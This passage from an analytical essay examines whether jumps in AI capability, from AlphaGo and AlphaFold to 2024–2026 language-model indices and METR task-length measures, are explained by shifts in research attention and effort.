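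Training AlphaGo's final networks took about four weeks in total on 50 graphics chips, not counting failed experiments. So AlphaGo does not fit the simplest effort explanation, that more resources push the old methods further. It fits well with the broader claim that attention brought better methods to Go sooner. Another group was already working toward the policy network, and the specialists thought even before the result that Google could speed up progress.

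Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from the same facts, arguing in a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go with very little innovation compared with earlier AI technology. A long series of small technical steps can therefore end in a sudden rise in ability. Borrowing from another field can produce this pattern, because the small steps made in that field would not appear in Go ratings.

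Another question in the wiki is whether progress was smooth inside DeepMind. Knowing this would help to decide between the two readings. The ratings of the partial versions suggest that releasing a version with only the policy network would have raised the record by about 490 points, and adding the value network later would have raised it by another 470, or about two ranks each time. The single large jump may be partly due to DeepMind's decision to publish both at once, though nobody outside the company knows the order of the improvements or how long they took.

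### Chess and image recognition

If neglect makes jumps more likely, measures that many groups compete to improve should be smoother. AI Impacts examined two that seem to qualify.

For chess, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings of the best program in each year from 1984 to 2018. It found no jump of ten years or more. The largest deviation was four years, in 2008. (Elsewhere the group dates what seems to be the same jump to 2007 and makes it a little over five years.)

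Even this deviation came partly from a change of hardware. The association began testing some programs on a much faster computer at the same time as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The new hardware alone raised the average program on the list by 120 points, more than two years of progress at the long-run rate of about 50 points a year. Other rating lists also showed a large rise without changing their hardware, so Rybka was a real advance.

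The chess list is smooth partly because the association runs programs on standard computers, which excludes jumps from special hardware. Deep Blue, which used 480 specialised processors to beat Kasparov, could not have appeared on it. A Go list with the same rule would also have excluded the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, though not necessarily the version that ran on one machine.

The evidence from image recognition is weaker still. In the ImageNet contest, programs label photographs, and every team in 2010 and 2011 mislabeled at least 25% of them. AlexNet, a neural network, reduced the error rate to 16.4% in 2012. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that the jump equaled three years of progress at the earlier rate if the trend is linear in the error rate, four if it is linear in the logarithm, and six if it is linear in the reciprocal.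 Two earlier contests are too few to show which trend is right.

AlexNet does not fit well as an example of smooth progress in a crowded field. Its jump of three to six years is about the same as the rough estimate for AlphaGo on one machine. A huge budget probably doesn't explain the jump, since most of the systems that OpenAI studied from that period trained on one to eight graphics chips. The contest was new, and AlexNet used a neural network, unlike its rivals. In these figures, AlexNet differs from AlphaGo less in the size of the jump than in the number of groups that had been working on the task.

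Chess therefore supports the idea that competition smooths progress, subject to the reservation about hardware, but ImageNet hardly tests it. Even if both supported it, two measures would be too few to establish the pattern.

### AlphaFold at CASP13

Protein-structure prediction is a harder test for the effort explanation, because many more people were already working on it. A protein is a chain of small units that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the sequence. Every two years the field holds a contest called CASP, in which groups predict structures that are not yet public. The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. A random guess gets about 20, the right overall shape about 50, and a structure correct in nearly every detail more than 90.

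DeepMind entered CASP for the first time in 2018, at CASP13, and its system, AlphaFold, came first in the category for proteins with unfamiliar shapes. AlQuraishi, who also competed, compared the result with the average rate of improvement over the contests from 2012 to 2016. AlphaFold improved on the previous best by about 1.8 times the expected amount, while the runner-up, from the Zhang group, made almost exactly the expected gain.

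AlphaFold's jump was small in AI Impacts' terms. It made 1.8 contests' worth of progress, or 3.6 years' worth, in two years, which put it 1.6 years ahead of trend. AlQuraishi warns that the baseline is short and that the difficulty of the proteins varies between contests. Scores had been nearly flat for about ten years before 2012, so a baseline that included those years would make AlphaFold look much further ahead of trend.

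AlQuraishi estimates that DeepMind's team had about 10 researchers, while dozens of academic groups had perhaps a few hundred between them. He thinks DeepMind's advantages were software engineering, computing power and coordination. Academic groups kept their methods to themselves until each contest ended, so the field learned from its results only once every two years. Large drug companies had spent almost nothing on the problem, and few of the competing groups had the resources of an industrial laboratory.

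Greater effort could explain the scores at CASP13. In *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, the blogger automatic-ally (2018) estimates that the best average score rose by about 18 points, from 40 to 58. If that is right, about 10 points of the rise were expected, and AlphaFold gained about 8 more. At 6.7 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, 8 points corresponds to a 16-fold advantage in computing power. A laboratory owned by Google could well have had such an advantage over a single academic group, but this can't be confirmed because no figure for AlphaFold's computing power is available.

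AlphaFold's method also mattered. Like its rivals, AlphaFold compared a protein with its relatives in other species, because parts of the chain that mutate together tend to be close together in the folded shape. Most rivals predicted only whether two parts touched, while AlphaFold predicted the probability of each possible distance between them and then searched for the shape that best fitted these predictions.

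AlQuraishi attributed about half of the improvement to such ideas and half to engineering. He thought the ideas also depended on resources, because DeepMind's team found its simple final method only after trying and discarding more complicated ones. Another researcher, Jinbo Xu, had independently started to predict distances, and the Zhang group had better software for the folding step. AlQuraishi thought the two combined might have rivalled AlphaFold. This is what one would expect if DeepMind's effort brought forward an advance that was already under way.

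### AlphaFold 2 at CASP14

In 2018 AlQuraishi also cautioned that the benefit of DeepMind's engineering might not recur, because a company like that enters a field for the first time only once. The effort model likewise implies that progress should have returned to roughly its old pace after a single increase in effort.

At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi (2020) recalled expecting in 2018 that scores above 90 on most proteins would take another ten years, so by his estimate the result came about eight years early. AlphaFold 2 made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, while its predecessor had done so for about a third. The next-best group performed roughly as well as AlQuraishi had expected the leaders to perform by 2022, so the rest of the field was not unusually slow.

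The eight-year figure is one specialist's forecast error, not a measured departure from a trend. If the expected gain is a steady 5 points a year, the rise from 58 to 92.4 is almost seven years of progress in two, or about five years ahead. This assumes that the last points are as easy to gain as the earlier ones, which AlQuraishi plainly doubted. It also compares an average for the hardest proteins with a median for all of them, so the true rise was probably smaller.

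Computing power alone cannot account for AlphaFold 2's improvement, even with a generous allowance for the change of targets. At the old rate of return, a rise of 34 points would take more than 100,000 times as much computing power. If the change of targets explains 10 of those points, the other 24 would still take nearly 4,000 times as much. AlphaFold 2 trained on 128 of Google's specialised AI chips for several weeks, which AlQuraishi calls a lot by academic standards but unsurprising for this type of problem. Known staff numbers also rose too little to explain the improvement, from about 10 researchers in 2018 to 18 people who shared first authorship of the description of AlphaFold 2.

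The method, however, had changed almost completely. The first AlphaFold took a statistical summary of related protein sequences as input. AlphaFold 2 repeatedly processed the sequences themselves, using its current prediction of the structure to select which to focus on next. DeepMind also trained the whole system together, from sequences to finished structure, instead of training a model to predict distances and folding the protein in a separate step.

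AlphaFold 2 is therefore better evidence than AlphaGo of a capability jump that effort does not explain. DeepMind was already in the field, its 2018 methods were public, and rivals had begun to use similar ones. Effort could still explain the jump if results lagged behind the work. The team had worked on the problem for about four years, and a sustained project may show little until its parts fit together. AlQuraishi gives most credit to the particular people involved and then to the way DeepMind organised their work, which counts of researchers or chips do not measure. Experienced specialists worked together on one problem for years, while academic groups lost students and postdocs just as they became skilled.

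## Breaks in capability measures since 2024

Language models have held the record for training compute since 2020, so the latest shift in research attention happened within one field. Until 2024, developers improved these models mainly by scaling up pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection. They have since put a growing share of their effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

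The dataset behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a rough idea of the size of the shift. The later stages of training for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about 22% as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning used about 10% as much compute as pre-training for OpenAI's o3, and between 10% and 100% as much for xAI's Grok 4, released three months later. The 100% figure is uncertain because it comes from a slide at xAI's launch event.

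As developers made heavier use of reinforcement learning, they also let models use more computing power while answering, and models began to write out their reasoning before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that all three changes arrived within a few months. The date of a break therefore can't show which of them caused it.

### How a capability index works

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. To compare models over a longer period, Ho and colleagues estimate the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together:

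*score = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>))*

Here *C<sub>m</sub>* is the ability of model *m*, *D<sub>b</sub>* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and the slope *α<sub>b</sub>* sets how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with ability. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) keeps the result between 0% and 100%. With a slope of one, a model scores 50% if its ability equals the difficulty, 73% if its ability is one unit higher, and 88% if it is two units higher.

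The fitting procedure starts with every ability and difficulty at zero, then adjusts them until the predicted scores match 1,324 real scores as closely as possible. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them. The scale is arbitrary, since adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fix one benchmark, a test of common sense called WinoGrande, at a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. The public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses a different scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The fit does not use release dates, so it does not assume any trend over time.

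The formula has no term for fields, so the list of benchmarks determines how much each field counts. Suppose coding ability grows by 1.0 unit a year, all other abilities grow by 0.4, and every test is equally informative. For the same models, an index with 30% coding tests would grow by about 0.58 a year, and one with 60% by about 0.76.

The mix of skills an index measures can also shift when its list of benchmarks stays the same. Under a least-squares fit, a benchmark on which a model scores 50% has about 28 times as much influence on the model's estimated ability as an otherwise identical benchmark on which it scores 95%. As models master the older tests, the index depends more on the newer and harder ones. If most of those test mathematics and code, the index will lean towards these fields even with no change to the formula. Ho and colleagues think their benchmarks probably lean towards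 mathematics and reasoning. They also acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

The single scale still predicts most results fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found two main components. One was close to their general ability score, and the other combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Coding and mathematics therefore don't always improve together, although developers have applied reinforcement learning to both.

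Another objection is that a bend in the ECI could disappear on a different, equally reasonable scale, because the spacing between scores depends on modelling assumptions. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 is not the same improvement as a rise from 115 to 130.

### The 2024 break in the index

Ho and colleagues fitted a kinked line to their ability scores and found a break in April 2024. The rate of progress at the frontier rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. The procedure also gave false alarms 38% of the time on average when run on artificial data without any acceleration, so they recommend it as a prompt for further investigation, not as proof.

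Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer data: 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 set a record.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Growth after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85-fold | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The kinked line had a slightly lower BIC than a straight one (47.0 against 50.4) and did better in about 80% of resamples. This is reasonable evidence for a break, though much weaker than the evidence for the 2018 slowdown in training compute.

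Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, but its estimated interval for when the acceleration began ends before September 2024, when the first reasoning model appeared. The fitting method explains part of the mismatch. Epoch AI required the two fitted lines to meet, so the fit can only match a sudden jump by starting to climb before it. If the index jumped in September, the method would date the acceleration some months earlier.

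In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability, allowing for a jump in the trend. It judged each curve by how well it predicted results up to six months ahead. On three of the measures (the ECI, METR's task lengths and a combined index of mathematics tests), the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI is confident that progress sped up but not about the exact growth rate.

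Epoch AI's September 2026 update gave rates of 14 points a year for models with reasoning and 6 for those without. On the day o1-preview came out, the trend line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the other, equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate. That is far below the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. The change in slope mattered more, adding about 16 points in two years. Reasoning models thus behaved much like a new field that enters a record series slightly above the leader and then grows faster.

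But models without reasoning also sped up. In Epoch AI's data, their highest score barely moved between GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2) and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.5), then rose by 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. This comparison depends heavily on its starting point, because GPT-4 scored unusually high for its time and its score is uncertain by about five points either way. Starting from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 avoids this problem, and the highest score still grew by only about 4 points a year up to Claude 3 Opus.

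The acceleration of 2024 therefore seems to have begun before developers released reasoning models, and to have affected other models too. One possible reason is that developers were already using reinforcement learning on code to train models that did not write out their reasoning. In that case, separating reasoning models from other models only roughly tracks the shift in research attention toward reinforcement learning.

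### The length of tasks that models complete

METR measures progress by the length of the software tasks that a model can complete. It pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and records how long they take when they succeed. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out a calculation equivalent to

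*p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)*

where *p* is the probability that the model succeeds, *t* is the time a human needs, and *β* describes how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. The headline figure is *h*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, which METR calls the "50% time horizon". It measures difficulty in human time, and models usually finish much sooner. The length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is typically about a fifth of *h*.

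METR found that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. Epoch AI separately tested METR's data and estimated that the trend broke in October 2024, when growth became 40% faster. This is less than the 75% speed-up implied by a change in doubling time from seven months to four.

These results do not independently confirm the break in the ECI. Many of the same models appear in both datasets, and Ho and colleagues could predict most of the variation in METR's task lengths from their own ability scores.

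| Model | Release | ECI | Task length (50% success) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 5 minutes | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 127 | 6 minutes | no firm estimate |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 39 minutes | no estimate |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 91 minutes | no estimate |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147 | 110 minutes | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
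| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 137 minutes | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 289 minutes | no estimate |

The task lengths in this table come from Epoch AI's copy of METR's data. METR's current figures differ somewhat because in March 2026 it corrected its fitting method, which had mistakenly included an extra penalty in the regression.

Human time may also be an uneven measure of how hard tasks are for AI. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, estimating this relationship from the data instead. It found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising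 it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

In 2024 the record task length rose from about 9 minutes to 39, mostly within this flat stretch, so METR's chart may exaggerate how much models improved that year. Task length doubled about every 3.7 months between Claude 3 Opus and o1. It then doubled every 3.9 months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the distortion can't explain that growth because models had left the flat stretch. If Nguyen and Fithian are right, keeping up nearly the same pace on METR's chart required faster improvement in 2025 than in 2024, and the real acceleration came later than it appears to on the chart.

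The figure for 2025 is uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to more than twenty. If the calculation ends instead with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model released the same week, the doubling time is about five and a half months. The measurements have since become less precise, because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

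### Progress outside code and mathematics

If the acceleration came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, other tasks should show less of it. The widest comparison is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR took published scores on nine benchmarks, estimated how long humans need for the questions, and calculated task lengths with nearly the same formula. It treated Tesla's driving system separately.

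| Field | Task length in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and contest mathematics | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | About an hour or more | Not meaningful |

Computer use was about two years behind software but improving at a similar rate. Driving improved far more slowly. METR did not estimate a trend for video because clip length was a poor guide to question difficulty.

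This comparison shows how fast each field was moving, not whether it had sped up, and most of the benchmarks are too recent to reveal a change in pace. They may also over-represent fast-moving fields, because researchers tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, and because tests that are cheap to run and score are easy to train for. METR had only one field with very short task lengths, so it could not tell whether neglected fields generally catch up or stagnate.

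Epoch AI's fourth measure, WeirdML V2, comes closer to a direct test. It asks models to solve unusual machine-learning problems, with only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress on it followed a single straight line, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions. Since WeirdML is a coding test, if this is right, the acceleration depended on how closely a task resembled the training, not only on whether it involved code. However, the test could easily have missed a break, because it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

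The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that most evidence on the effects of reasoning techniques comes from mathematics and programming, and that experts disagree about whether the gains will extend to other fields. An acceleration in law, management or nursing is possible, but none of these measures covers such work.

### Research judgement in December 2025

A later break appears in a measure that developers may never have targeted. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results, a skill they call "experimental research taste". Each of the eight tasks poses a problem in AI research, such as selecting training data. The model under test proposes experiments, and a second model, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. This separates judgement from programming skill. A run ends after the model has used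 one graphics chip for 40 hours, or after 120 hours in total.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same tasks and kept the best attempt at each. They calculated a "compute multiplier" for every model. If the expert reaches a given score after 40 hours of chip time and the model after 20, the multiplier is two. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.07, meaning the expert needed about 7% of o1's computing time to match its final result. The best of the 20 models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, scored 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

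A Chow test with an unknown break date put a break at 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before that date (interval 6.6 to 54) and every 3.0 months after it (1.7 to 5.0). The bootstrap probability of a break this strong arising by chance was below 0.1%.

A general acceleration in AI does not explain this break. GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out the same day, scored 155.1 on the ECI, almost exactly on the existing trend. Jaffe and Sherburn also plotted the multiplier against the ECI instead of the date, and the break remained. The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index before the break and with every 4.6 points after it.

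However, the trend in the quality of the models' final results showed no significant break (*p* = 0.12). Measured as a share of the expert's score, quality doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Both measures come from the same runs, so the break may partly reflect how the multiplier converts scores into computing time.

For example, suppose an expert's score reaches 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40, and earlier gains follow the same pattern. Each extra tenth then doubles the multiplier. If one model improves from 0.2 to 0.4 and another from 0.5 to 1.0, both double their score, but the first model's multiplier doubles twice and the second's doubles five times. If final scores grew at a steady percentage rate, the multiplier would therefore grow faster and faster as models approached the expert's score. Researchers who want to save computing time may still prefer the multiplier,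 but a break in it does not necessarily mean that models suddenly began to improve faster.

There is no sign of a matching shift in research attention either. Jaffe and Sherburn suspect that laboratories may not yet train directly for this skill, in which case it improved as a by-product of other work. Using more computing power for thinking could also have contributed. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, which would mean no effect. An increase of 1.38 times equals only about six weeks of progress at the recent pace.

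TasteVal also tests whether gains depend on a visible score. In four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and removed the feedback, which cut the multipliers of both models they tried by half or slightly more. But from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.0, the multiplier rose about eightfold with feedback and ninefold without it. Though the sample is small, this suggests that recent progress was not confined to problems with an explicit score.

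### Separate curves for base models and reasoning

Faster growth since 2024 might also be the steep part of a curve that will soon flatten. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* argues for this possibility using METR's data. It treats the base model and reasoning as two technologies that multiply each other:

*task length = γ<sub>1</sub> × base × (1 + γ<sub>2</sub> × reasoning)*

Each technology follows an S-curve, which grows almost exponentially at first, passes an inflection point halfway up, and then levels off. In the fitted model, base models passed their inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its inflection point on 6 June 2026.

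The paper also fits a single S-curve to the 15 record-setting models up to November 2025. This curve fits better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340, and its inflection point is 6 June 2025. The comparison favours curves that match the latest models because it measures errors in minutes rather than percentages. A 20% error is about 30 minutes for a model near the end of the series but about one minute for GPT-4. The paper states that it compares fits to past data and aims to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to replace them.

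Later results have exceeded the ceiling implied by the single curve. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point, which this fit places in June 2025. The record was then roughly 100 minutes, so the implied ceiling is near 200 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which the fit did not include, was 289 minutes. By April 2026 the longest task length was about 17 hours, according to a summary by the website Globaia. METR considers figures that high unreliable, but even a third of that length would be well above the ceiling.

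The pace also surprised people close to the measurements. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher calculates that the 2019 to 2025 trend implied a task length somewhat below 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecasts the researcher made at the start of the year seemed much too conservative after about a month.

The two-component version is harder to reject because it predicts fast growth until about June 2026. After that, it predicts that further gains in reasoning could at most double the task length, not counting any remaining growth from base models. METR's tasks are too short to test this prediction.

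The ECI rose in a nearly straight line from September 2024 to June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5. No model in Epoch AI's data had beaten that score by mid-August, when the trend line had reached 164.5. The record was then about seven weeks behind the trend, which is within Epoch AI's 90% range, and an earlier gap between records lasted more than three months. TasteVal's data run slightly later, and its best result comes from Opus 5.5, which is newer than any model in Epoch AI's data. So there was no clear plateau by autumn 2026, but too little time had passed to rule one out.

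Epoch AI's best-fitting curves also separate reasoning models from the rest, so the two camps agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. They disagree about whether the trend line for reasoning models will bend, and past data alone can't settle that.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute

A general surge in hardware can't explain why capability sped up. Total training compute kept growing at about fivefold a year during the acceleration. According to Epoch AI, growth in the combined capacity of AI chips sold each quarter slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year from 2024.

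OpenAI's largest models fell below the compute trend. Fivefold annual growth from GPT-4 would have put GPT-5's training compute at about 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Epoch AI estimates that it used 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, about 15 times less, with a range from 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Epoch AI also concluded that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier. GPT-5 still scored 12 points higher on the ECI.

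One possible reason is that reinforcement learning initially used much less compute than pre-training. If it starts at 1% of pre-training compute, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9%, and another tenfold increase, from 10% to 100%, raises the total by 82%. While reinforcement learning was small, a developer could therefore expand it enormously on a medium-sized model with less compute than it would take to pre-train a much larger one.

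This resembles catch-up growth in a field, except that it occurs in a stage of training, and it should end in a similar way. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Grok 4 may already have been near that point in July 2025. Beyond that point, a developer can keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same rate only if total training compute rises quickly again.

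By a rough calculation, increased training compute accounts for about a fifth of the gain in ability from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Ho and colleagues used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much ability rises with compute when the training method stays the same. At their average rate, the threefold increase in compute between the two GPT models would have raised ability by about 0.19 units, but the actual rise was 1.05. The estimate is crude because the Llama families differ from one another and none consists of reasoning models.

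The remaining four fifths came from better methods, better data, and letting the model compute for longer while answering. All of these take effort that isn't counted in the final training run's compute, such as running failed experiments and writing practice problems for the model. A shift in attention can therefore raise capability sharply even as the usual measure of attention falls.

### Google DeepMind's above-trend model

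Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, but its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, Decrypt reported in October 2026. That month, the company attributed the higher score to more computing power and organisational investment. It saw no significant acceleration in its AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code.

The explanation is plausible, because a fairly small increase in effort can put one model above trend. Epoch AI's figures illustrate this, though DeepMind's index has a different scale. If compute doubles 2.3 times a year and the ECI rises by 14 points a year, each doubling adds at most about 6 points. A model three points above trend would then need about 40% more compute than expected. If only half of past progress came from compute, the model would need twice the expected compute.

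To check the claim, outsiders would need to know how much the company's spending rose and how far above trend the model was. They would also need to see whether progress over the next few models returned to its old rate, as the effort explanation implies, or stayed faster.

Conditions may differ between companies. Globaia reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. If both accounts are right, a single industry-wide trend could hide a break at one laboratory behind steady progress at another.

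### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics shows some of the fastest growth on record. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's approach to Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. The best model's 50% task length rose from 0.09 hours (about five minutes) in March 2025 to 4.28 hours in March 2026, a 47-fold increase. A line fitted to the seven record-setting models gives a doubling time of about 75 days.

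The ECI rose by 14 points in roughly the same twelve months, which is its usual rate. The surge was therefore specific to this kind of problem, or to the use of human solving times to measure difficulty. The endpoint is also uncertain, because only three or four of the 50 problems take people longer than the best models' estimated task lengths. For Claude Opus 4.6, one of the leading models, the 90% interval runs from 1.8 to 9.3 hours.

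Forecasters also underestimated progress on harder mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of difficult research-style questions. In a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts gave a 50% chance that models would answer 55% of its undergraduate-level problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030. The writer Benjamin Todd reports in a review of forecasts that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, though this score and the experts' forecasts may not cover the same problems.

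More research attention is a natural explanation for these breaks. Epoch AI states that laboratories have explicitly targeted mathematics and programming, partly because a computer can check the answers. It does not estimate how many researchers or chips they moved, so the returns-to-effort test that worked for AlphaGo and AlphaFold cannot be applied here. The Project Euler results show that effort during use matters, since wrapping software around an unchanged model was associated with substantially longer task lengths. Some of the rise in mathematics scores may therefore reflect how much work developers and testers let a system do on each problem, as well as what it learned in training.

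## How well shifts in attention predict breaks

Breaks are easier to explain by shifts in attention than to predict from them. Epoch AI could name mathematics as a target of the laboratories' training, for example, but outsiders don't know how much effort the laboratories moved or when. Predicting a break requires a measure of attention that is available before the break and doesn't already reflect the results.

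### Measures of attention

Papers are the easiest measure to obtain, because they are public and usually state their topic. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Fewer than 340 papers concerned language models in every year through 2022. The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Language models had held the record for training compute since 2020, so a forecaster who relied on conference papers would have noticed the shift about three years late.

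The later move to reinforcement learning barely shows up in the same counts. Papers on it rose from about 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, but the conferences grew nearly as fast, so the topic's share of all papers rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%. Papers with the keyword "reasoning" rose from 47 in 2024 to 216 in 2025, but by then the first reasoning models were already out and Epoch AI's capability index had begun rising faster.

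How fast a topic appears to grow also depends on how analysts define it. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares the number of papers in 2022–2024 with the number in 2019–2021 and finds that seven of the ten fastest-growing topics were in vision. The number of papers on large language models grew 2.39-fold. Khanbayov and Kurban calculate a similar ratio for the phrase "large language models" and get about 300, probably because few researchers used the phrase before 2022. A forecaster who expected breaks wherever the number of papers was growing fastest could have chosen either vision or language, depending on the dataset.

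Universities also account for a larger share of papers than of the largest training runs. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) found that purely academic teams had become less common in research that needs a lot of computing power, especially on large general-purpose models. A company can therefore shift a huge budget without much effect on the number of papers.

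Paper counts may still help to locate neglected topics, where a well-funded newcomer could most easily multiply the existing effort. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) sorts AI research into 150 topics and finds that it has become more concentrated since about 2012. This suggests that many topics are neglected, but does not show when anyone will invest in them.

Counting authors comes closer to measuring the workforce. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) describes a dataset of 223,703 authors and 115,235 machine-learning papers, most of them from an online repository with separate categories for language and vision. Some of the repository's other categories, such as "learning", cover several fields. In addition, 22,056 authors could not be matched to a second database.

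A headcount also gives newcomers the same weight as experienced specialists. Earlier research found a "pivot penalty" for established scientists who change field. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds one even among applicants to doctoral programmes. Those who changed discipline and enrolled were less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptional work. Moving from vision to language is a smaller change than switching discipline, but newcomers may still need time before they affect a field's results.

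Money and computing power can move faster than people, but companies rarely publish budgets by field. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, note that the chipmaker NVIDIA's revenue rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. This shows a shift towards AI as a whole, but not shifts between fields within it. Estimates of training compute are more specific, but they appear only after a model's release, and many recent models have none.

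Benchmark submissions are public and prompt, but every new record is itself a submission, so records can't rise without some activity. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) compared the number of submissions to several language benchmarks with the gap between human and machine scores. It found no clear relationship among benchmarks with few submissions. On the two most popular, both versions of a reading test called SQuAD, machines had far surpassed people. Popularity may have caused this progress, but early success may also have attracted more teams.

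The worst measure of attention for predicting breaks infers a laboratory's emphasis from its models' scores. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, fitted a line through 34 models' scores on a coding test and a science test. A model well below the line has a low science score for its coding ability, so Amin calls it "coding-rich". Over four releases, DeepSeek's models went from 11.2 points above the line to 4.7 points below it, which Amin interprets as a change in training priorities.

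That interpretation may be right, but it describes the scores without explaining them. Letting OpenAI's GPT-5.4 use more computing power while answering moved it 7.8 points relative to the line, with no change in its training. Amin acknowledges that the measure is "descriptive, not causal".

| Measure of attention | Availability | Rough delay | Risk of circularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers | Public, by topic | One to three years | Low, though good results attract papers |
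| Preprints and their authors | Public, with some gaps | Months | Low, though good results attract authors |
| Spending and staff | Rarely public for one field | Varies | Low |
| Training compute | Estimates for some models | Until release or later | Complete if the break is in compute itself |
| Benchmark submissions | Public | Days or weeks | High, since every record is a submission |
| Emphasis inferred from scores | Public | None after release | Complete |

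### Jumps in features that few people try to maximise

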